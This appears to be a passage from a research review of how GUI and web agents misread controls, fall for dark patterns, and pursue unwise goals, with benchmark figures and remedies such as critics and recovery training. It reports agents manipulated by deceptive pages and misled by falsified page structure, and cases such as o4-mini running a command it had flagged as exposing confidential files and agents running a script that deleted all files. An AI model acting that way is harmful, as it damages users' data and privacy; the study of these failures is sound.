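UI-TARS clicked the deceptive element almost twelve times as often as Qwen3-VL-4B, mostly because Qwen neither completed the task nor clicked that element in 91.5% of cases. The last column leaves out such cases. The difference that remains could easily be chance, since Qwen's figure there is based on only 17 tasks.

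*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that the higher-performing agents were the most vulnerable, because weaker ones often couldn't interact with the deceptive elements.

Agents can fall for dark patterns even on tasks they are able to finish. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, dark patterns succeeded against the main agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for people. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly all the tasks. The dark patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7% as the Qwen2.5-VL models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and from 37.6% to 71.2% when Gemini-2.5-Flash was allowed more reasoning.

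In one example, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to buy the best air fryer and closed a pop-up promoting one of the products. With a small reasoning budget, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large reasoning budget, it later returned to the pop-up, treated it as a possible sign of quality and bought the promoted product.

Another model recognized that the wording was a trick and correctly worked out that opposing "not allowing" data sharing meant allowing it. It was trying to refuse, but it misjudged the effect of the button and chose "Yes".

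*DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* reach different conclusions about whether agents are worse than people, mainly because they test different traps. Agents in *SusBench* almost always resisted fake claims of popularity, while most agents in *DECEPTICON* usually fell for them. The *SusBench* example is a free trial offer, which an agent can decline without affecting its task. An agent looking for the "best" product has more reason to treat popularity as evidence. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues also made their generated designs harder after seeing how an agent handled them, which may have raised the agents' failure rates. But agents did worse than people on the copies of real sites too.

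Newer models reverse the trend towards greater vulnerability, at least in online shopping. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the one product that best met a user's wishes in simulated marketplaces. Across five model families, agents bought it in 78.6% of cases on neutral pages but only 17.3% when the marketplace promoted other products. With such promotion in the general store, GPT-5 never found the best product. GPT-5.6-Sol found it in 51.7% of cases with little reasoning and 90.0% with more. But even with more reasoning, it failed in all 50 attempts when the store had 2,112 products, because it never looked beyond the first of 88 pages of results.

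In most of these failures, the agents stopped searching too early or gave weight to preferences the user hadn't expressed, which has little to do with misreading controls. Li and colleagues found only 23 cases in which an agent saw the best product and then rejected it because the agent had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact. Usually the agent confused the listed price with the full price. Accurate prices can also mislead agents. When search results showed the price of a product's basic version instead of the price of the version the user needed, GPT-5.6-Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts.

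### Misreading a control or pursuing a bad goal

An agent can also understand every control and still do something unwise. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) call this blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks. Some become harmful only in context, such as posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Others are ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. On average, nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, set out to do the unwise thing in 80.8% of cases and completed it in 41.3%. The researchers kept only tasks that reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

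The researchers also read the records of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini to see whether the agents had recognized the problem. In 186 of 213 unwise attempts (87%), the agents missed the harm or contradiction. In the other 27, they recognized it and continued. In one run, o4-mini warned that a command would let anyone read and change the user's confidential files, suggested a safer command and then ran the unsafe one anyway.

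The 87% is the rate of failures to recognize harm, not of misread controls. When a user asked for an air conditioner to be set to 160°F, Qwen2.5-VL-7B entered the number correctly but failed to recognize that the temperature could be harmful.

Other cases are closer to attribute errors. When asked to share notes with someone the user barely knew, GPT-4.1 left the permission on "Full Access". It may have overlooked the setting, misunderstood what it allowed or considered it acceptable. In another task, agents chose between two scripts by guessing what each script did from its name, as agents also do with buttons, and ran one that deleted all the files.

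As in the "View" button case, repeating the task with the missing fact supplied would help to identify the cause. If GPT-4.1 then restricted access to the notes, it had likely misread or overlooked the setting; if it still granted full access, the cause would be its judgement about what to share. In the air conditioner case, the explanation would probably make no difference.

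## What reduces these errors?

Researchers have tried training agents differently, giving them more information about controls, checking their actions and showing them earlier examples. Almost none of this work measures attribute errors separately, so its effect on them mostly has to be inferred from how each method works.

### Training an agent to describe the screen first

Jin and colleagues train agents to write out each step in a fixed order. They adapted the order from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a decision-making model from military strategy.

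1. Observe: the agent describes the layout, state and key elements of the screenshot.
2. Orient: it relates them to the task and its previous actions.
3. Decide: it chooses an action and the part of the screen to act on.
4. Act: it gives the action with its coordinates or text.
5. Check: it reviews its reasoning, compares the action with it and writes a summary for the next step.

In a shopping task, for example, the agent notes that an item is used and costs $209.00, compares this with an offer it saw earlier, decides to add the item to the cart and outputs the click. It then confirms that the click matches the decision. This check comes after the action in the same output, so it can flag a mistake but can't prevent one unless the software holds back flagged actions.

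The training has two stages. The first fine-tunes the agent on 3,000 examples, with reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-MAX. This stage leaves the part of the agent that encodes images unchanged, so any improvement must come from how the agent uses the encoded image. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 6,000 examples. The agent produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

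The score, or reward, has two parts:

R = R_format + R_action

R_action = T × (1 + wP)

T is 1 if the action type matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if the coordinates or text match too. The weight w is 1 for actions that need a location, such as clicks, and 0.5 for actions such as typing. R_format gives one point for including all the required parts and one for observing, orienting and deciding in that order.

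Suppose the recorded action is a click on "Save", and the agent uses the correct format each time:

| Agent's action | Action reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on "Save" | 0 × (1 + 1) = 0 | 2 |
| Click on empty space beside "Save" | 1 × (1 + 0) = 1 | 3 |
| Click on "Save" | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 4 |

A wrong gesture on the right button, here a long press, therefore scores lower than a click that misses the button. The training method, GRPO, compares each score with the average for the same prompt, which is 3 here, so it discourages the long press, encourages the correct click and leaves the missed click about as likely as before.

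This gives the agent a useful training signal for choosing gestures, but only for gestures in the data. The action list has no drag, so the agent can't learn to drag a slider. Long presses are probably too rare for the agent to learn much about them. If they make up 0.09% to 0.36% of the examples, as in the two phone test sets mentioned earlier, about 4 to 14 of the 4,000 reinforcement learning examples that aren't pure grounding would be long presses.

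The reward also doesn't check whether the agent's description is true. An agent that describes a switch as off when it is on still gets both format points. And because the reward accepts only the recorded type of action, typing 20 into a number box scores zero if the person who recorded the task clicked the slider instead.

### How much each part of the training helped

Jin and colleagues repeated the training with some parts left out. The table shows the resulting hallucination rates on HR-Pool, with Gemini-3 as the judge.

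| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.54% | 54.46% | 41.27% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.17% | 34.01% | 35.80% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 35.81% | 30.90% | 29.98% |
| Fine-tuning with structured reasoning | 29.33% | 26.91% | 29.13% |
| All three | 24.98% | 21.28% | 21.73% |

Training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate by 32.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 18.4 of those points, structured reasoning for 9.8 and reinforcement learning for 4.4. Structured reasoning helps about as much when added last, lowering the rate by 10.8 points in an agent that already had the other two kinds of training.

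UI-TARS, which already had extensive training in operating software, gained only 5.5 points from fine-tuning. This suggests that part of Qwen's larger gain came from learning skills UI-TARS already had, such as operating a phone.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning the datasets' conventions. AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey supply two-thirds of the training examples and all of the action tests. The test tasks are separate from the training tasks but follow the same recording conventions, such as when a step counts as "wait". On AndroidControl with step-by-step instructions, UI-TARS chose the right type of action in 93.9% of steps after training, up from 73.9%. On GUI-Odyssey without such instructions, its step success rate stayed at about 63%.

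ScreenSpot-Pro tests agents on other data, but it measures only whether they find the element. Qwen's score on it fell from 22.6% to 17.3% after fine-tuning, even though its hallucination rate on HR-Pool improved greatly. The full training raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 31.3%. There is no comparable outside test of whether the agents choose better gestures.

The judges read the agents' reasoning, so a well-organized explanation might make a wrong action look more convincing. There is no sign that the Qwen3-VL judge favoured reasoning in the style of a related model, since it reported slightly higher error rates than Gemini-3 for all three trained agents.

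Jin and colleagues give no separate figure for attribute errors in the text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing them. They highlight fewer relation errors in Qwen and fewer instruction and context errors in the specialized agents. Their three worked examples involve an invented arrow, a misplaced click and an ignored instruction. StaR, the similar training method for switches, provides more direct evidence that agents can learn to take a control's state into account.

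### Giving the agent the control's role, state and actions

An agent can also get information about a control directly from software. Tactile, a tool layer by Liu and colleagues, combines the accessibility tree, recognized text and, where necessary, regions of the image into a list of possible targets. Each entry includes the target's role or text, state, position and supported actions, and the source of that information.

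If a button supports a press command, Tactile can send that command instead of clicking at coordinates. If it has only recognized text to identify a control, it clicks the centre of the text. It then checks for evidence of the expected change, such as a newly ticked box, and records when that evidence is weak. For risky actions that affect the outside world, its rules make finding the control, drafting, verifying and submitting separate steps.

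With a good entry for the tint slider, the agent wouldn't have to infer the state or the gesture. But the name "Tint" alone doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what tint is.

Liu and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on macOS tasks with and without Tactile.

| Tasks | Codex alone | With Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.06% | 50.00% |
| Good accessibility data | 45.22% | 55.26% |
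| Limited accessibility data | 27.78% | 33.33% |

Tactile's gain is larger where the data is good, which fits the idea behind the method. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 150 tasks, 36 of them with limited data. On those 36, Tactile would lead by 12 successes to 10. Even the overall difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also report gains of 2 to 11 percentage points for four agents on 96 tasks. These figures are an upper bound, because a task counted as solved "with Tactile" if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one of which didn't use Tactile. Three attempts without Tactile would probably have raised the scores too.

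### When the interface data is missing or wrong

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines the accessibility data in collections of screens for training GUI agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that need a description have none, though the true share may be lower because some unlabelled images are only decorative. Among input controls, 73% lack a description and 69% also lack hint text.

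A control without a description can still have a role and a state, so the agent may learn that it is an enabled button that can be pressed, but not what pressing it does. Missing descriptions therefore mainly make it harder to judge function. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* recommends using the image alongside the accessibility tree to recover the missing meaning.

Wrong data can be worse than missing data, because the agent has no obvious reason to look elsewhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested this by changing text in a web page's underlying structure while leaving the screenshot alone. In one example, the screen shows "Reservations" but the structure contains "Budget Truck". They measured how often a model abandons what it can see:

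Perception–fusion gap = (cases read correctly from the screenshot alone but answered from the structure when the model has both) / (cases read correctly from the screenshot alone)

The gap was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for InternVL3-8B, which means that GPT-5.4 gave up about half of its correct readings when the structure contradicted them. On unedited live websites where the structure was out of date by the time of the screenshot, models followed the outdated value in up to 88% of cases. These were mostly fast-changing items such as clocks and price tickers, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary buttons.

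The more capable models relied mainly on the image to identify icons and types of control, so a stale text value in the accessibility tree is probably more dangerous than a wrong role. For example, an agent might accept a tint value of 0 from the tree even if it sees +20 in the image.

In live tests, models that formed a wrong belief because of a conflict at the first step recovered on their own at most 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared four remedies. Only one, a check that detects conflicts and makes the agent look at the screen again, reduced both the influence of the wrong data and the number of failed tasks. Warnings in the prompt didn't reliably change the models' behavior.

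A tree can also leave out facts about the state of the interface when the agent acts. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* lists keyboard focus, windows that cover a control and whether scrolling can reach it among the details that tools fail to pass on, and recommends checking the data against the live interface before acting. Liu and colleagues add that some controls list actions that don't reliably work, which creates a false affordance in the data. Correct data helps only if the agent uses it, which GPT-5 apparently failed to do with the "TabButton" in the study of blind users.

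### Checking an action before it happens

A second model can check an action before the agent executes it. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called HIVIG to do this. HIVIG receives the screenshot with an X drawn at the proposed coordinates. It identifies the element under the X, predicts what the action will change and compares this prediction with the task. If it rejects the action, it gives the type of error and an explanation, and the agent can revise the action once.

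The X keeps the critic from relying too heavily on what the agent writes. In one case, an agent wrote that it would click the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates on "Catalog". An earlier critic approved the click because the stated intention made sense, but HIVIG detected the mismatch.

Lee and colleagues created training examples by turning correct actions into wrong ones, using 12 types of error. Several concern attributes or lie close to them:

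- A "semantic error" is a well-aimed action based on misunderstanding a word, icon or convention, such as clicking "Sign Up" to log in. This is an error of function.
- "Timing and latency neglect" includes using a disabled button or acting while a page is loading, so it covers some misread states.
- "Observation neglect" means searching for an element that is already visible, which Jin and colleagues would probably call an attribute error.
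- "Parameter vector miscalibration" includes scrolling in the wrong direction or not far enough. The gesture is right, but the agent carries it out badly.

None of the 12 types plainly describes clicking a slider that must be dragged. The critic might still reject the click if it predicts no effect, but it has probably had little training on this mistake.

Some of the training examples may also be mislabeled. Three of the researchers tried to pick the correct action in each of 50 pairs without seeing the labels. Their majority choice matched the original labels only 72.3% of the time, so some of the actions labeled as errors were probably reasonable.

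HIVIG also keeps a summary of what the agent has achieved so far. The researchers tested the two functions separately on 154 web tasks.

| Help from the critic | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 30.5% |
| Checks each action | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summarizes progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

Across web, phone and Windows tasks, the full system raised the average success rate from 31.0% to 38.3% for Qwen and from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini. But much of the benefit comes from remembering progress, which has little to do with reading controls. When the action check was added to the summary, Qwen solved only three more web tasks and Gemini only four more, and each result comes from a single run.

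The full system took 17.4 seconds per step with Qwen, compared with 8.2 seconds for the agent alone. The delay may be worthwhile for an action such as sending a message, which no later check can undo.

### Comparing the screen before and after

When an agent can safely try an action, it can check the result. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) has a phone agent describe the screen change it expects from each action, then check at the next step whether the action worked. If the screen hasn't changed, the agent has to work out why before trying again. This is useful when an agent clicks a slider's thumb instead of dragging it, because a thumb that hasn't moved suggests the wrong gesture. However, the recovery template requires the correct target and corrected parameters, which may lead the agent to click somewhere else instead of trying a drag.

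Checking the result of an action can itself go wrong. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu et al., 2026) examined 223 failed OSWorld runs by GUI-Owl-32B, which used a separate step to judge each action. Wrong judgements caused 61 of the failures. In 43 of those, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the changes correctly but misjudged whether the action had worked.

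One method separates describing what changed on screen from judging whether the agent's action succeeded. A program compares screenshots from before and after the action pixel by pixel, draws numbered boxes around the changes and marks where the agent acted. The model then describes each change. For this step, it receives the type and coordinates of the action but not its purpose, so that it doesn't just report what it would expect to see. After it discards irrelevant changes, such as an updated clock, it receives the agent's intention and judges the result.

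This made the judgements about 7% more accurate. Task success, averaged over four models with three runs each, rose by 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks. Kimi-K2.5, for instance, went from 52.4% to 59.7% on OSWorld. The method increased the time per task by about 13% to 16%.

If an agent tried to turn Bluetooth on but turned it off, the program would mark the switch, and the model could detect that it had moved the wrong way. The check is weaker against errors about what an element does. If an agent mistakes tint for colour strength and uses the tint slider, the slider moves as intended and the action looks successful unless someone notices that the photo has the wrong colours.

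### Training agents to recover

Noticing a mistake is only useful if the agent can correct it. Bu and colleagues produced training data from agents' mistakes. They had agents attempt each of 20,000 computer tasks several times, then returned to points where an attempt had gone wrong and continued from there. A model compared the failed attempt with neighbouring ones and generated advice for the agent on how to recover.

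To test whether the source of the mistakes matters, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four mixtures of 100,000 examples each. They then placed each trained version in tasks where another agent had already made an error.

| Training examples | Noticed the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| The same, with 10% human corrections | 17.2% | 11.5% |
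| The same, with 10% recoveries from agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| Agents' attempts only, including 10% recoveries | 32.1% | 22.1% |

Recordings of people correcting their own mistakes barely improved agents' success rate, while the same number of recoveries from agents' mistakes nearly doubled it. People and agents make different mistakes. For example, a person is unlikely to click a slider's thumb and wait, so human recordings will rarely show how to recover from that.

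Adding more correction data can hurt performance. Raising its share of the examples from 10% to 30% lowered success on ordinary OSWorld tasks from 21.4% to 14.8%. Bu and colleagues suggest that too much of this data makes agents reflect ineffectively.

An agent must also be able to carry out a correction. GPT-5.1 noticed about as many errors alone (33.9%) as it did with Jedi-7B, a model that locates screen elements for it (34.6%). But when it took over directly after an error, it completed only 23.4% of the tasks alone, compared with 55.8% with Jedi-7B, because the pair was much better at acting on the screen.

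Recovery is also more likely when an error is caught early. RoTS-32B, the largest model with recovery training, succeeded in 49.7% of cases when it took over immediately after the error, but in only 33.2% when it took over five steps later. These results cover all kinds of error, so they don't show whether the training helps more with misread controls than with other errors, such as skipped steps.

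### Showing the agent how similar controls worked before

An agent can also consult examples from earlier tasks. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* compares two ways to do this with GPT-5.4-mini. The first adds full screenshots from relevant past tasks. The second, AGMem, stores a small image crop of the region that an action affected, with the action and a short description of its purpose. AGMem searches only past tasks similar to the current one and retrieves five examples at a time. It also stores corrections separately, for use when the agent seems to have made a mistake.

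In one task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it looked in the "Slide" menu. With a full screenshot from an earlier task, it chose the correct sidebar icon, but its click missed. A crop of the icon helped it recognize the icon and click it accurately.

The table gives the results on 316 OSWorld tasks. The last four columns show the share of tasks with each type of failure.

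| Memory | Success | Misread screen | Hidden operation not found | Grounding error | Cognitive failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% | 82.6% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% | 75.0% |
| Crops, ordinary search | 25.8% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 67.1% |

Full screenshots helped a little overall but made hidden operations and accurate clicking harder, perhaps because they contain many irrelevant details. Cropping produced most of the improvement in success.

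The steep fall in misread screens is harder to interpret. Going from ordinary crops to the full AGMem system reduced them by 36 percentage points but raised success by only 1.4, or about four tasks. Most of the tasks in which the agent no longer misread the screen must have failed for other reasons. The model that labelled the failures may also have treated the two sets of records differently.

AGMem didn't help on the 50 WebForge tasks, where every version of the agent completed just one. With AGMem, the agent's score for single actions on AgentNetBench rose from 25.8% to 28.8%, but the memories come from AgentNet, which is in the same family of data as the benchmark. The memory may contain no useful examples for an unfamiliar program.

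### Matching the remedy to the attribute

The results above come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method works best. The table compares how each method could plausibly help agents read an element's appearance, function and interaction.

| Remedy | Appearance and state | Function | Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluClear training | Makes the agent describe the control, but doesn't reward accuracy | Adds little knowledge of unfamiliar programs | Penalizes wrong gestures, but includes no drags |
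| Interface data | Supplies the state if it is up to date | Helps if the control has a clear name | Lists the supported actions |
| Critic before the action | Can catch a disabled button | Can catch a misunderstood icon or label | Has no specific error type for it |
| Screen comparison afterwards | Can catch a switch that moved the wrong way | Helps only if the result looks wrong | Can show that a gesture did nothing |
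| Recovery training | Helps once the agent notices the error | Helps once the agent notices the error | Can teach another attempt with a different gesture |
| Crops of past actions | Show what the control looks like | Show what it was useful for | Show a gesture that worked |

For the Bluetooth switch, the best remedy is probably current interface data, such as the accessibility tree, which gets its information from the program itself. The same model may just repeat its misreading if it looks again. If the tree disagrees with the model's reading, the agent has a reason to look more closely.

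The agent first needs an action that can set the tint slider's value. Comparing screens can then show whether the value changed. If the agent drags the slider but stops at the wrong value, the remaining problem is position, and a hint about where to operate may help more, as it did for Gemini-2.5-Flash on FineState-Bench.

The agent didn't know what the "View" button led to. It could learn this from documentation or a relevant memory, or by opening the menu. A clearer image or a list of supported actions would probably not help.
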